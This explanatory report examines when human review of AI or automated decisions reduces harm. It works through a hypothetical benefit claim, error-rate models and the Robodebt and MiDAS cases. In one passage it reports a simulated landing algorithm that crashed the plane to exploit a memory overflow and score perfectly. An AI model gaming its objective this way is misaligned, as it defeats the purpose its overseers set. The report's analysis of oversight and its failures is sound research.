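# Human-AI collaboration in information systems as a safeguard against the harms of AI-only systems

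## What are AI-only systems and human-AI collaboration?

In human-AI collaboration, a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute to a decision or a piece of work. In an AI-only system, the output takes effect without a person first judging the individual case. Organisations now use AI in deciding who gets a social benefit, a job interview, a loan or a course of treatment. Keeping a person involved in such decisions has become a common response to fears of biased or mistaken AI. However, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that adding a human to a process does not by itself lead to better outcomes.

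These decisions take place inside information systems. OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, defines an information system as a set of components that help to gather, analyse, maintain and distribute data. It counts people and procedures as components, along with hardware, software, networks and data. A benefits office's information system therefore includes the caseworker, the claim form and the rule that every claim needs two payslips, as well as the computer. Researchers have never agreed on one definition. In *Defining information systems as work systems*, Alter (2008) counted this among the discipline's obstacles and proposed a definition that covers totally manual, partially automated and totally automated systems.

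### One benefit claim, five arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a woman loses her job and claims a benefit to help with her rent. She declares no income for March. Tax records show that her old employer paid her that month, but the payment was holiday pay from the previous year, which the benefit's rules disregard. Her claim is valid, but the records make it look false. The outcome depends on how the benefits office divides the work between AI and people.

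1. A person decides alone. The caseworker opens the file, sees the payment, rings the employer and grants the claim. The office's software stores the documents and prints the letter, but it produces no recommendation.

2. AI advises and a person decides. Before the caseworker opens the file, the system compares it with past claims and puts a line at the top: refuse, undeclared income. No letter goes out until she has reached a decision of her own and entered it. She can still ring the employer, though she now starts from a suggestion that she would have to contradict.

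3. AI decides and a person must approve. The system drafts the refusal and places it in a queue, where it stays until the caseworker approves or rejects it. Here a finished decision exists before she has looked at anything. Agreeing with it takes one click, and disagreeing takes a phone call.

4. AI decides while a person watches. The refusal goes out the same evening. A supervisor has a screen showing the day's decisions and can stop one of them or halt the whole system. She may well notice that refusals have doubled since Monday. She is unlikely to notice this one.

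5. AI decides and a person appears only on appeal. The refusal goes out and nobody in the office looks at the file unless the claimant objects. If she does, a caseworker finds the holiday pay and reverses the decision some weeks later, by which time she may owe two months' rent. If she does not know that she can appeal, the error stands.

Engineers and regulators usually describe these arrangements in terms of a loop. A human is "in the loop" when they must act before the system's output takes effect, which covers both advice and approval. A human is "on the loop" when they watch the system act by itself and can intervene. A reviewer is a person who checks an output and can change it, and an override is a reviewer's decision to replace the output.

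The watched system and the appeal-only system are both AI-only, because the refusal reaches the claimant before anyone has judged her case. An office that runs on fixed rules instead of AI can work the same way, and people usually call these older systems "fully automated". Watching becomes collaboration whenever the supervisor steps in, so a watched system can be AI-only for nearly all of its claims and collaborative for a handful.

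### Why the border is disputed

It can be hard to establish whether a person judged the case first. If the caseworker with the approval queue has 600 letters to clear in a working day of seven and a half hours, she has 45 seconds for each, which leaves no time to ring an employer. The claimant then gets whatever the system produced, even though there is formally a human in the loop.

The EDPS gives more weight to how a system is used in practice than to its form. Its concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. If an operator treats an output as valid mainly because a machine produced it, the EDPS reasons, the decision is in effect automated. It calls this "quasi-automation", a term it takes from Wagner (2019). The EDPS wants organisations whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to presume automation and set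 up their oversight as though the system ran by itself, though it does not class every advisory system as automated decision-making.

The system also influences the decision before it makes a recommendation. By the time it advises a caseworker to "refuse", it has already sorted the data, treated some of it as relevant and drawn inferences from it. The caseworker sees only the result, so she can reject the recommendation without learning what the earlier steps left out.

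In Poland, human reviewers of an algorithm's decisions had authority mainly on paper. According to the EDPS, the country's public employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Client advisers had the power to change the category, but heavy workloads, too little training and a lack of clear guidelines made that power hard to use, and some local managers discouraged or even forbade changes. Where a manager had forbidden changes, the system was fully automated in practice, even though an adviser was formally involved.

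In 2017, police in Durham, in northern England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision but frequently followed the tool's rating. The EDPS treats this as a classic case of automation bias, but frequent agreement alone cannot show that, because officers who check every rating carefully will also agree with most of them if the tool is accurate. To know whether the officers were deferring to the tool, we would need to know what they looked at before agreeing and what they did with the ratings that were wrong.

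UK law uses a similar test. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, defines a decision as "solely automated" when it has no meaningful human involvement. Its example is a social security system that automatically decides, based on a claimant's profile, whether to pay a benefit and how much.

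No information system is AI-only as a whole, because people chose the training data, wrote the benefit rules and will hear the appeal, and the textbook definition counts them as components of the system. But their involvement does not help the claimant when the refusal arrives, so the definition of an AI-only system is based on the individual case.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise the image of a human "in the loop", which they trace to remote-controlled machinery. In such machinery, sensors send data to a controller, which sends commands back to the moving parts, and this loop can be extended to include a human supervisor. A benefit decision has no such loop, because the data come from the tax office and the landlord while the outcome goes to the claimant. In everyday speech, a person "kept in the loop" receives information but need not act on it. The label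 can therefore suggest firm control when the person is only copied into an e-mail. Wilson and colleagues call its careless use "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, because it lets a supplier imply safety without showing what the human does.

Their criticism applies more to the label than to the distinction behind it. Wilson and colleagues want people to ask, among other design questions, whether the machine acts unless somebody stops it or only after somebody tells it to, which is the difference between a human "on" the loop and a human "in" the loop. The answer does not cover what the reviewer can see, how much time there is, or whether a change has any effect.

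### Augmentation and synergy

Even a reviewer with time and authority may not improve the decisions, depending on the baseline used for comparison. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish augmentation, where the human-AI team does better than the human alone, from synergy, where the team does better than either the human or the AI alone.

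Suppose, as an invented example, that the benefits office rechecks 100 old claims. Caseworkers alone decide 70 correctly, the AI alone decides 85, and caseworkers working with the AI decide 80. This is augmentation, because the team gets ten more claims right than the caseworkers alone, but it is not synergy, because the team gets five fewer right than the AI alone.

Adding a competent person can lower the score. The AI decided 85 claims correctly and 15 wrongly. Suppose the caseworkers corrected 6 of the wrong decisions but changed 11 of the correct ones to wrong. The score would then be 85 + 6 − 11 = 80. Someone who counted only the corrections would think the arrangement worked well. To achieve synergy, the caseworkers would have to correct more decisions than they spoil, but they can do much worse and still achieve augmentation if the AI is good to begin with.

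In this example, a manager who compares the team only with the unaided office will report a success and miss the loss. The difference matters in practice because Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found augmentation without synergy on average in experiments with generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

Augmentation can still be the right goal. Vaccaro and colleagues note that it is a useful measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, or where the AI does not fit human values. The scores also cover only what somebody chose to measure. If the office counts correct decisions, its figures don't show whether claimants got a hearing or whether the errors fell mostly on one group. Someone who wants to keep the caseworkers despite the five missing claims has to argue on grounds like these, or find a way for them to spoil fewer decisions.

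### From "man-computer symbiosis" to information systems research

The hope that people and computers could do better together than either could alone dates from the early years of computing. In the spring and summer of 1957, the American psychologist and computer researcher J. C. R. Licklider recorded how he spent his working hours. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) proposed a close partnership in which machines would take over such work. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, judge the results and handle the very rare cases for which the program had no routine. Computers would do the routine work between decisions, fast enough for the two to think a problem through together.

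Licklider distinguished symbiosis from what he suggested calling "humanly extended machines." These were large systems of his day that had started out as fully automatic and fallen short, so their operators mainly did whatever the engineers had found infeasible to automate. An approval queue in a benefits office looks much more like one of these systems than like the partnership he had in mind. He also expected symbiosis to be temporary. He thought machines would eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and guessed that there would be 15 years of fruitful partnership before then, though he added that it might be 10 or 500.

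Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart described computers as part of a system for increasing what a person can do. In *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, Tong (2026) sees the two men's ideas as the start of a dispute that still divides designers over whether to build AI as a teammate, following Licklider, or as a tool under human control, following Engelbart.

Research on aircraft and other complex machinery produced a finer scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. The benefits office might collect tax records automatically, analyse them with AI, leave the decision to a caseworker and have the computer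 send the money. The paper also argues that automation changes human work instead of simply replacing it, as when a caseworker who used to investigate claims now approves letters.

Information systems researchers took up the subject as AI spread through online platforms. Rai, Constantinides and Sarker, in *Next-Generation Digital Platforms*, an editorial of March 2019 in the journal *MIS Quarterly*, divided what they called human-AI hybrids into three types:

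- In substitution, AI takes over a task from people. Their examples include Swedish banks that put virtual assistants named Aida and Nina on customer service work in place of staff.
- In augmentation, people and AI keep separate roles and improve each other's work. An engineer enters the goals, materials and cost limits for a new part, the software generates a large number of possible designs, and the engineer explores them. The help can also run the other way, as when people correct an AI system's errors or check that it keeps to ethical standards.
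- In assemblage, people and AI come together for a task as it arises and work as one unit, so that their roles are no longer separate. A surgeon operating with an AI-powered robot is one example. Rai and colleagues had not yet seen it on the online labour markets that they were writing about.

In this report, "augmentation" means a way of working, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues use it to mean a result. Working this way doesn't guarantee that result, since a caseworker and an AI system may share a task very well and still do worse than the caseworker would alone.

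*Artificial Intelligence and Management* (Raisch and Krakowski, 2021) argues that automation and augmentation, in which people and AI work together, cannot be neatly separated. An organisation chooses one or the other for a given task at a given moment, but over time and across tasks each depends on the other. Overemphasising either one sets off a self-reinforcing cycle that harms the organisation and society. Raisch and Krakowski started from three business books that, like much advice to managers, recommended augmentation and advised against automation.

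Their argument is theoretical, but the benefits office can illustrate it. In the first year, caseworkers correct the system's recommendations on rent claims, and the office trains it further on those corrections. In the second year, the system handles simple rent claims well enough for the office to let it settle them alone. The caseworkers move to files with conflicting records, where they again work with the system's advice. The office trains the system on these corrections too, so the caseworkers who serve as the safeguard also help make the next group of claims AI-only.

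## Why should a human reviewer reduce harm?

The caseworker in the benefits office costs money and slows every claim down, so the office needs a reason to keep her. Supporters of human review tend to give several reasons at once. Ahmed, Anni and Rony (2026), in *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration*, describe a form of synergy that they call "complementarity". AI contributes large-scale computation and pattern recognition, and people contribute contextual judgement, ethical reasoning and knowledge of their field. The full argument for a human reviewer contains at least five claims:

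- People make mistakes on different cases from the machine, so they can correct some of its errors.
- People know things that are not in the data.
- A person in the process limits how fast an error spreads.
- A person can explain the decision and answer for it.
- Society owes people a human judgement on grave matters.

The arguments about mistakes, knowledge and speed are predictions. An office could test them by handling some claims with a caseworker and some without, and comparing the results. The argument that society owes people a human judgement is a moral one, and no error count could refute it. The argument about explanation and responsibility is both predictive and moral. The office can test whether claimants get an explanation they can use, but not whether somebody ought to answer for a refusal.

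Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, want lawmakers to be clear about what role a human should play before they require one. They list several possible roles, such as correcting errors, taking over in an emergency, giving reasons for a decision, and protecting the dignity of the person it affects. Someone who is right for one role may be useless in another. For example, a technician who can shut the whole system down in a minute may be unable to explain a decision about rent to the claimant it affects.

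### Different mistakes and different knowledge

Some machine errors would be obvious to almost anybody. Crootof and colleagues describe an algorithm that had to land a simulated plane on an aircraft carrier with as little force as possible. A huge force overflowed the program's memory and registered as a very small one, so the algorithm learned to crash the plane and got a perfect score. They also describe a "long tail" problem, in which training data contain few examples of unusual situations, so a system learns least about them. A caseworker who has never seen a particular kind of holiday pay can still work out what it probably is.

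The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) called the abilities of leading AI systems "jagged" because the systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in longer tasks. These weak points shift as models improve, so caseworkers who learned to spot last year's errors may miss new ones. Storey, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, argue that generative AI is also much harder to predict than earlier machine learning. If they are right, an office can't simply list the likely errors in advance and write a rule against each.

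*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates two ways of using staff to review food benefit cases in the United States. In one, staff review only the cases that AI has flagged. In the other, they also carry out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases. The simulation assumes that the AI can't detect some types of error. Even when the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect, reviewing flagged cases alone brought 21 jurisdictions to the target, while the combined approach brought 27. When the AI flagged only 60 per cent of the detectable errors, the figures were 17 and 25. The gap follows partly from the assumption about undetectable errors, so the simulation can't show how common such errors are. It does show that better detection of some types of error doesn't replace human review of the cases AI leaves unflagged.

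A human reviewer may also have knowledge that the machine lacks, even if the machine reasons perfectly well from its data. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data and leave out qualitative data, which changes the nature of the decision. The EDPS gives the example of undocumented hardship in a welfare claim, and says that a system should alert a person to such cases and hand them over when necessary. People also have what Crootof and colleagues call tacit knowledge, which they have learned from living among other people and could not easily write down as rules. But a caseworker has to use her extra knowledge or seek it out. If she doesn't call the employer, for example, she has the same misleading tax record as the machine.

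### Limiting how fast an error spreads

Once an office has put a system into use, the same inputs should usually produce the same output. This consistency helps when the system is right, but a system that is wrong about holiday pay will refuse everyone who has it, possibly on the same evening. Ten caseworkers would take weeks to get through those claims and probably wouldn't all make the same mistake. An approval queue slows the system's decisions, which gives the office some time to catch such a mistake. The case for a pause is even stronger with AI agents, which carry out many steps by themselves.

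The pause is only useful if reviewers can keep up. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that AI output can grow much faster than the time people have to review it. Beyond a certain volume, reviewers must skip some outputs or check each one less thoroughly, and either way they find a smaller share of the errors.

Suppose that the office issues 600 decisions a day and the system gets 5 per cent of them wrong, which makes 30 errors. The caseworkers correct 40 per cent of these errors, so they fix 12 and let 18 through. The office then doubles the volume to 1,200 decisions a day without hiring anybody, and the hurried caseworkers correct only 20 per cent of the errors. The system now makes 60 errors a day. The caseworkers still correct 12, so a manager who looks only at the number of corrections will see no change, but 48 errors now get through.

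Review can also come too late. The EDPS mentions systems that pick out people for arrest and search. An officer may check the match and release the suspect, but only after the arrest. Delays also cause harm, since a claimant who waits three weeks for a valid claim to be processed still has to pay her rent.

### Explanation and responsibility

Institutions have long experience questioning human decision-makers and finding faults in their reasoning. At an appeal, a caseworker can say which documents she read and why she believed one over another. Crootof and colleagues contrast human decision-makers with algorithms, whose failures can be hard to identify afterwards because the company keeps the design secret or the system is too complex.

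The reviewer can explain only her own part, though, not how the system arrived at "refuse, undeclared income". Her presence may even make it harder to find out who was responsible. After two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, Boeing initially blamed the pilots. As Crootof and colleagues recount, investigators then found a design flaw in the automated flight-control system. They also found that Boeing had misled the regulator about the system, so the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it.

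Adding a human reviewer does not guarantee that anyone takes responsibility. Ahmed and colleagues describe "moral outsourcing" in defence, where people under stress hand ethical responsibility to a system because it appears objective. The reviewer then blames the machine, and the organisation blames the reviewer. Review makes someone responsible only if the person who answers for a decision had enough knowledge and power to make a different one. Whether that person is also legally responsible depends on the applicable law.

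### Does society owe people a human judgement?

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, base the moral claim on "role-reversibility", the idea that people who judge should be open to judgement themselves. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror can look at the defendant and think that she might have been in his place, and the same rules bind them as equals. No court will ever try a piece of software, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors once it also has robot defendants.

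In a second article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that this reason would hold even if machines came to produce better results by every measure. They add that a humane legal system needs mercy, which role-reversibility makes easier and which, in their view, cannot be automated even in principle. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide "individual justice", the idea that each case deserves assessment on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. A system that learned from past claims treats the woman with the holiday pay as an example of a pattern.

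One reply is that role-reversibility is valuable because of its effects. Judges who could one day face a judge themselves may be more careful and less cruel. If a machine could produce the same effects another way, that reason for having a human judge would disappear. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez would have to answer that who judges us matters in itself. I don't see an experiment that could decide between these positions, so it helps to keep them separate from claims about accuracy.

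Defenders of the moral claim also need to state its limits. The claim is much stronger for a prison sentence than for a parking permit. It also requires actual judgement, and a caseworker who has 45 seconds for each letter isn't giving anyone individual justice. An office might satisfy the claim better by offering a proper hearing to those who want one than by rushing through a review of every file.

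### Human review in information systems research

In information systems research, the argument often starts from fairness. Teodorescu, Morse, Awwad and Kane published *Failures of Fairness in Automation Require a Deeper Understanding of Human-ML Augmentation* in *MIS Quarterly* in 2021 ("ML" stands for machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data). Automated methods of making a system fair often fail in complex situations, and skewed training data can produce skewed decisions, so the article proposes adding people. It classifies the ways of doing so by whether a human or a machine makes the final decision and by how complex the standard of fairness is. The examples below come from *Machine learning systems need informed (i.e., human) oversight* (2021), a summary published by Boston College, where two of the four researchers worked.

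| Final decision | Standard of fairness | Type | Example | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Simple | Reactive oversight | Checking loan applicants' identities | Examine the outcomes and give developers clearer fairness goals if needed |
| Machine | Complex | Proactive oversight | Filtering posts on social media | Vet feedback by hand and guide the model at an earlier stage |
| Human | Simple | Informed reliance | Examining a patient's skin with AI | Learn how the software may be systematically unfair |
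| Human | Complex | Supervised reliance | Rating job candidates on video interviews | Double-check the recommendations |

The typology helps an organisation decide where to put people, but it does not specify when they make decisions fairer. In the video interview example, the second check can even come from another automated system, so an argument for checking an output twice does not by itself justify using a human reviewer.

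### When does review lower the number of errors?

Three numbers determine the result: the AI's error rate, e; the reviewer's catch rate, c; and her false override rate, f, which is the share of the AI's correct outputs that she changes. This assumes that each claim can only be granted or refused, so changing a wrong decision always makes it right.

After the review, some of the AI's errors remain because she missed them. They make up e(1 − c) of all cases. She has also introduced some new errors by changing correct decisions, and these make up (1 − e)f. So the error rate of the team is:

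e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The AI alone has an error rate of e. Review lowers the number of errors only if the team's rate is below that, which simplifies to:

ec > (1 − e)f

The left side is what she corrects and the right side is what she spoils. Take 10,000 claims and an invented reviewer with a catch rate of 40 per cent and a false override rate of 3 per cent:

| | AI error rate 10% | AI error rate 5% |
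|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI alone | 1,000 | 500 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 400 | 200 |
| Correct decisions she spoils | 270 | 285 |
| Errors after review | 870 | 585 |

She removes 130 errors with the weaker AI but adds 85 with the better one, even though she works as before, because there are fewer errors for her to find and more correct decisions for her to spoil. She breaks even when e = f/(c + f), or 0.03/0.43, which is close to 7 per cent. In practice c and f would probably change as well. If the better AI gets the easy claims right, the remaining errors may be harder to catch.

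Someone who believes that claimants have a right to a human judgement could still keep the reviewer at an error rate of 5 per cent, although this would lead to 85 more wrong decisions in every 10,000.

### When some errors are worse than others

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose instead that most of the AI's errors are wrongful refusals, which can cost people their homes, while most of the reviewer's wrong overrides are payments that the office can later recover. If a missed AI error counts as three times as bad as a wrong override, then at an error rate of 5 per cent the AI alone does 500 × 3 = 1,500 units of harm. With review, 300 missed errors and 285 wrong overrides do 300 × 3 + 285 = 1,185 units, so review again reduces harm.

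With this weighting, the break-even error rate falls from about 7 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. At an error rate of 5 per cent, review reduces harm overall if a missed error is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrong override. Choosing the weight is a value judgement, and the office should make it before seeing the results. Otherwise, the office could pick a weight that justifies almost any arrangement.

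Review also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) shows that, for software that reads fields from financial documents, review lowers the expected loss only if it reduces the chance of an error by more than the cost of a review divided by the loss from an error. In the benefits example with the weaker AI, review cuts the error rate from 10 to 8.7 per cent. If a wrong decision costs £500, this saves an average of £6.50 per decision, so review is worthwhile at £5 but not at £10. Because these amounts vary between kinds of decision, a single threshold for sending decisions to review is unlikely to be the best policy.

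To use any of these conditions, the office has to know how often its AI is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for showing that an error rate is below some level. The reviewer divides 3 by that level and has to check that many outputs without finding an error. In one experiment, an AI model drafted 140 briefs and made no errors of its own. If the briefs count as independent, a generous assumption, its error rate was below 2.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Review was worthwhile only above 4.5 per cent, so people could have skipped it. To show that its AI's error rate is below the 7 per cent break-even point, the benefits office would have to check about 43 decisions without finding an error, or about 120 for the 2.4 per cent point. However, an auditor who trusts the same misleading tax records as the AI may miss its errors.

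### Independent and shared errors

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an independent second opinion can add. In a hypothetical example, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. Among a million people, 1,000 are ill, and the doctor flags 700 of them along with 9,990 healthy people. Someone the doctor flags therefore has only a 6.5 per cent chance of having the disease, and the same is true of someone the AI flags.

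If the doctor's and the AI's errors are independent, they both flag 490 of the ill and only about 100 of the healthy, so someone flagged by both has an 83.1 per cent chance of being ill. But if they read the same scan and the same shadows mislead them both, the second flag could add nothing, and the chance would still be 6.5 per cent.

Shared errors can also cause review to increase the number of wrong decisions at the benefits office. In the earlier example, the AI makes 1,000 errors in 10,000 claims. If half of these come from records that mislead the caseworker just as badly, she catches none of that half. She still catches 40 per cent of the other 500, or 200, so her overall catch rate falls from 40 to 20 per cent. If she still changes 270 correct decisions to wrong ones, there are 1,070 errors after review. Review then adds 70 errors instead of removing 130. Shared information might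 also make her agree more often when the AI is right, which would lower f. If f fell to 1 per cent, review would again reduce errors, so the office needs to measure both f and her catch rate.

### The overlap model

Amin and colleagues model this problem mathematically. In their model, a person and an AI system each have some of the available pieces of evidence, or "cues", about an unknown quantity. The overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. If the AI uses ten cues and the caseworker already knows eight of them, the overlap is 80 per cent and the AI can add only two new cues.

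The model assumes "correlation neglect", a habit found in earlier experiments, where people treat two sources as independent even though both rest on the same evidence. The caseworker sees the payment in the tax record and suspects undeclared income. When the system recommends refusal based on the same record, she counts the payment twice and becomes too confident. If she knew exactly which cues she and the system shared, she would count each one once, and the advice could never make her judgement worse.

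The model contains no catch rate, but a reviewer who takes the machine's agreement as confirmation has less reason to phone the employer, so she is less likely to correct an error she shares with the machine.

The measure of loss is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. Let p be the strength of what everyone knew beforehand, h the strength of the person's information, a the strength of the AI's, and λ the overlap. The expected losses are:

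- Human alone: 1/(p + h)
- AI alone: 1/(p + a)
- Human with AI advice: 1/T + 2λa/T², where T = p + h + a

The term 1/T is the loss if the two sources really were independent, and the other term is the penalty for overlap. Setting p and h to 1 gives these losses, where lower is better:

| | Weaker AI (a = 0.5) | Stronger AI (a = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| AI alone | 0.667 | 0.476 |
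| Human with AI, 20% overlap | 0.432 | 0.368 |
| Human with AI, 85% overlap | 0.536 | 0.517 |

With either AI, the team is the best option at 20 per cent overlap but does worse than the human alone at 85 per cent. At the higher overlap, the office should leave the decision to the caseworker while the AI is weaker than she is and to the AI once it is stronger, with no stage in between at which the two should work together.

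With these values, the jump happens whenever the overlap is above 75 per cent. Below 50 per cent, a human with AI advice always does better than a human alone. Between 50 and 75 per cent, advice from a weak AI makes the human do worse, a stronger AI makes the team the best choice, and an even stronger AI does better alone. Even at low overlap, the AI alone eventually does best if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. These results depend on correlation neglect. In the same model, a person who combined the evidence perfectly would always improve on the AI alone.

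Amin and colleagues have not measured overlap in real workplaces and leave this to future research. They expect overlap to stay fairly stable as AI improves, because a better system draws more cues from the same pool, and roughly the same proportion of them will be new to the person. But overlap can change when the work changes. Pieper (2025), in *How AI Helps to Compile Human Intelligence*, warns that people who converge on a shared view of what an AI should know may become less able to use their own distinct strengths. In the benefits office, overlap would fall if caseworkers spent less time rereading tax records that the AI had already processed and more time phoning employers. If the office then gave the AI transcripts of those calls, overlap would rise again.

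## What happened when the human check was removed?

Few organisations publish figures on how often their automated decisions are wrong, but fairly detailed ones exist for an Australian debt scheme, Michigan's unemployment agency and YouTube. Each let software make decisions affecting large numbers of people without a human check, and the mistakes later came to light. None kept a comparison group of cases that staff still handled in the old way, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from removing the human check. A bad rule, pressure to save money or an unfair burden of proof can do similar damage when caseworkers make the decisions.

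The Australian and Michigan systems ran on fixed rules, so they belong to the older, "fully automated" kind. YouTube's software had learned from examples. An ongoing lawsuit alleges that Workday's software, which many employers use to handle job applications, also learned from examples.

### Robodebt

"Robodebt" is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government introduced in 2015 to recover overpaid social security benefits. Recipients report their earnings every fortnight, while the tax office's figures often cover a whole year. Before the scheme, staff looked into mismatches between the two and could ask an employer when the person had earned the money. Under Robodebt, software spread the tax office's total evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the result. Recipients who disagreed had to find payslips or other evidence, sometimes for work from years before. *Robodebt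 Royal Commission*, a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year.

This method, called income averaging, is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Suppose instead that a man has no work from July to December and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The first A$100 he earns in a fortnight doesn't affect the benefit, and every further dollar reduces it by 50 cents. In January he starts a job that pays A$2,000 a fortnight, and he stops claiming. By the end of the tax year in June, he has earned A$26,000.

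| | What happened | What averaging shows |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight, July to December | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Earnings per fortnight, January to June | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight, July to December | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit paid over those 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

He reported his income truthfully and owes nothing, but now has to disprove a debt of A$5,850. *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, a Conversation article by an expert who wrote a report for the later public inquiry, explains that many people who don't work standard full-time hours are unlikely to have stable earnings over a whole year. Students are especially exposed because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

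*Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a Royal Commission, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million, often through private debt collectors. Field's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the number of debts at more than 400,000. The prime minister later spoke of more than 500,000 victims.

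Heavy public criticism of the scheme had begun by the end of 2016. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous rulings in which the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, struck down the use of averaging. People who appealed got a human judgement, often the right one, but the department kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not stop raising debts solely on that basis until November 2019, the month in which lawyers filed a class action. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year. In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, and Scott Morrison, then prime minister, apologised.

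Catherine Holmes led a Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, into the Robodebt scheme. It reported in July 2023 that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's description of a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes wrote of dishonesty and collusion to conceal the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and of the lengths to which public servants went to please ministers "on a quest for savings". The commission recommended, among other things, more review and oversight of automated decisions.

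The government settled the first class action in November 2020. According to a timeline from The Conversation, it agreed to repay A$751 million it had unlawfully collected, plus A$112 million in interest. After the Royal Commission's findings, lawyers appealed against that settlement in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. Attorney-General Rowland announced the deal, subject to Federal Court approval, in *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement* and called it potentially the largest class action settlement in Australian history. Legal and administrative costs would bring the total to nearly A$550 million, according to Michael West Media's *Record-breaking settlement for robodebt victims* (2025). Late registration closed on 15 May 2026, and Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says only people registered by then would be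 considered for payment.

A caseworker who phoned the employer in the example would have learned that the job started in January and could have prevented the false debt, but one under orders to divide the annual figure by 26 would have produced the same debt more slowly. People also designed and defended the scheme, and people staffed the bodies that Holmes found ineffective as checks, including the Ombudsman and the Tribunal. The unlawful rule and the burden of proof explain why the individual debts were wrong. Removing staff made it cheap to issue those debts to hundreds of thousands of people, and removed the person most likely to have phoned the employer.

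### MiDAS

Michigan's staff-run system had its own problems. Carr recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that the Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. Around the same time, the state auditor found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years. The agency hired private companies to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), partly to reduce fraud and partly to raise revenue.

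From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used MiDAS to identify fraud and assess penalties. According to the Associated Press (2017), state law set penalties at 400 per cent of the overpayment, so an overpayment of $1,000 could lead to a penalty of $4,000. People lost their tax refunds, and the state took money from their wages. Carr reports that some lost their homes or went bankrupt, and that when claimants challenged the findings, neither the agency nor the state could produce supporting evidence. WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases to refund $21M* adds that in July 2017 the state dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

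Claimants sued, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, pressed for a full review. The best-known result came from the first stage, when the agency re-examined 22,427 of the 53,633 cases MiDAS had flagged and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The agency then turned to findings with some staff involvement and by May 2017 had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 it had reviewed, as it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The final figures appeared that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

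| Fraud findings | Reviewed | Reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone, first review | 22,427 | 20,965 | 93% |
| Some staff involvement, by May 2017 | 14,454 | 6,872 | 47.5% |
| Computer alone, final | 40,195 | about 34,200 | 85% |
| Referred to an investigator, final | 22,589 | about 9,900 | 44% |

The 93 per cent figure is therefore too high for the whole computer-only group. If the first 22,427 cases are all among the final 40,195, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the other 17,768.

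The reversal of a MiDAS fraud finding also didn't always mean that the claimant had been entitled to the money. The agency said that in most cases people had received benefits they should not have had, but had not intended to commit fraud.

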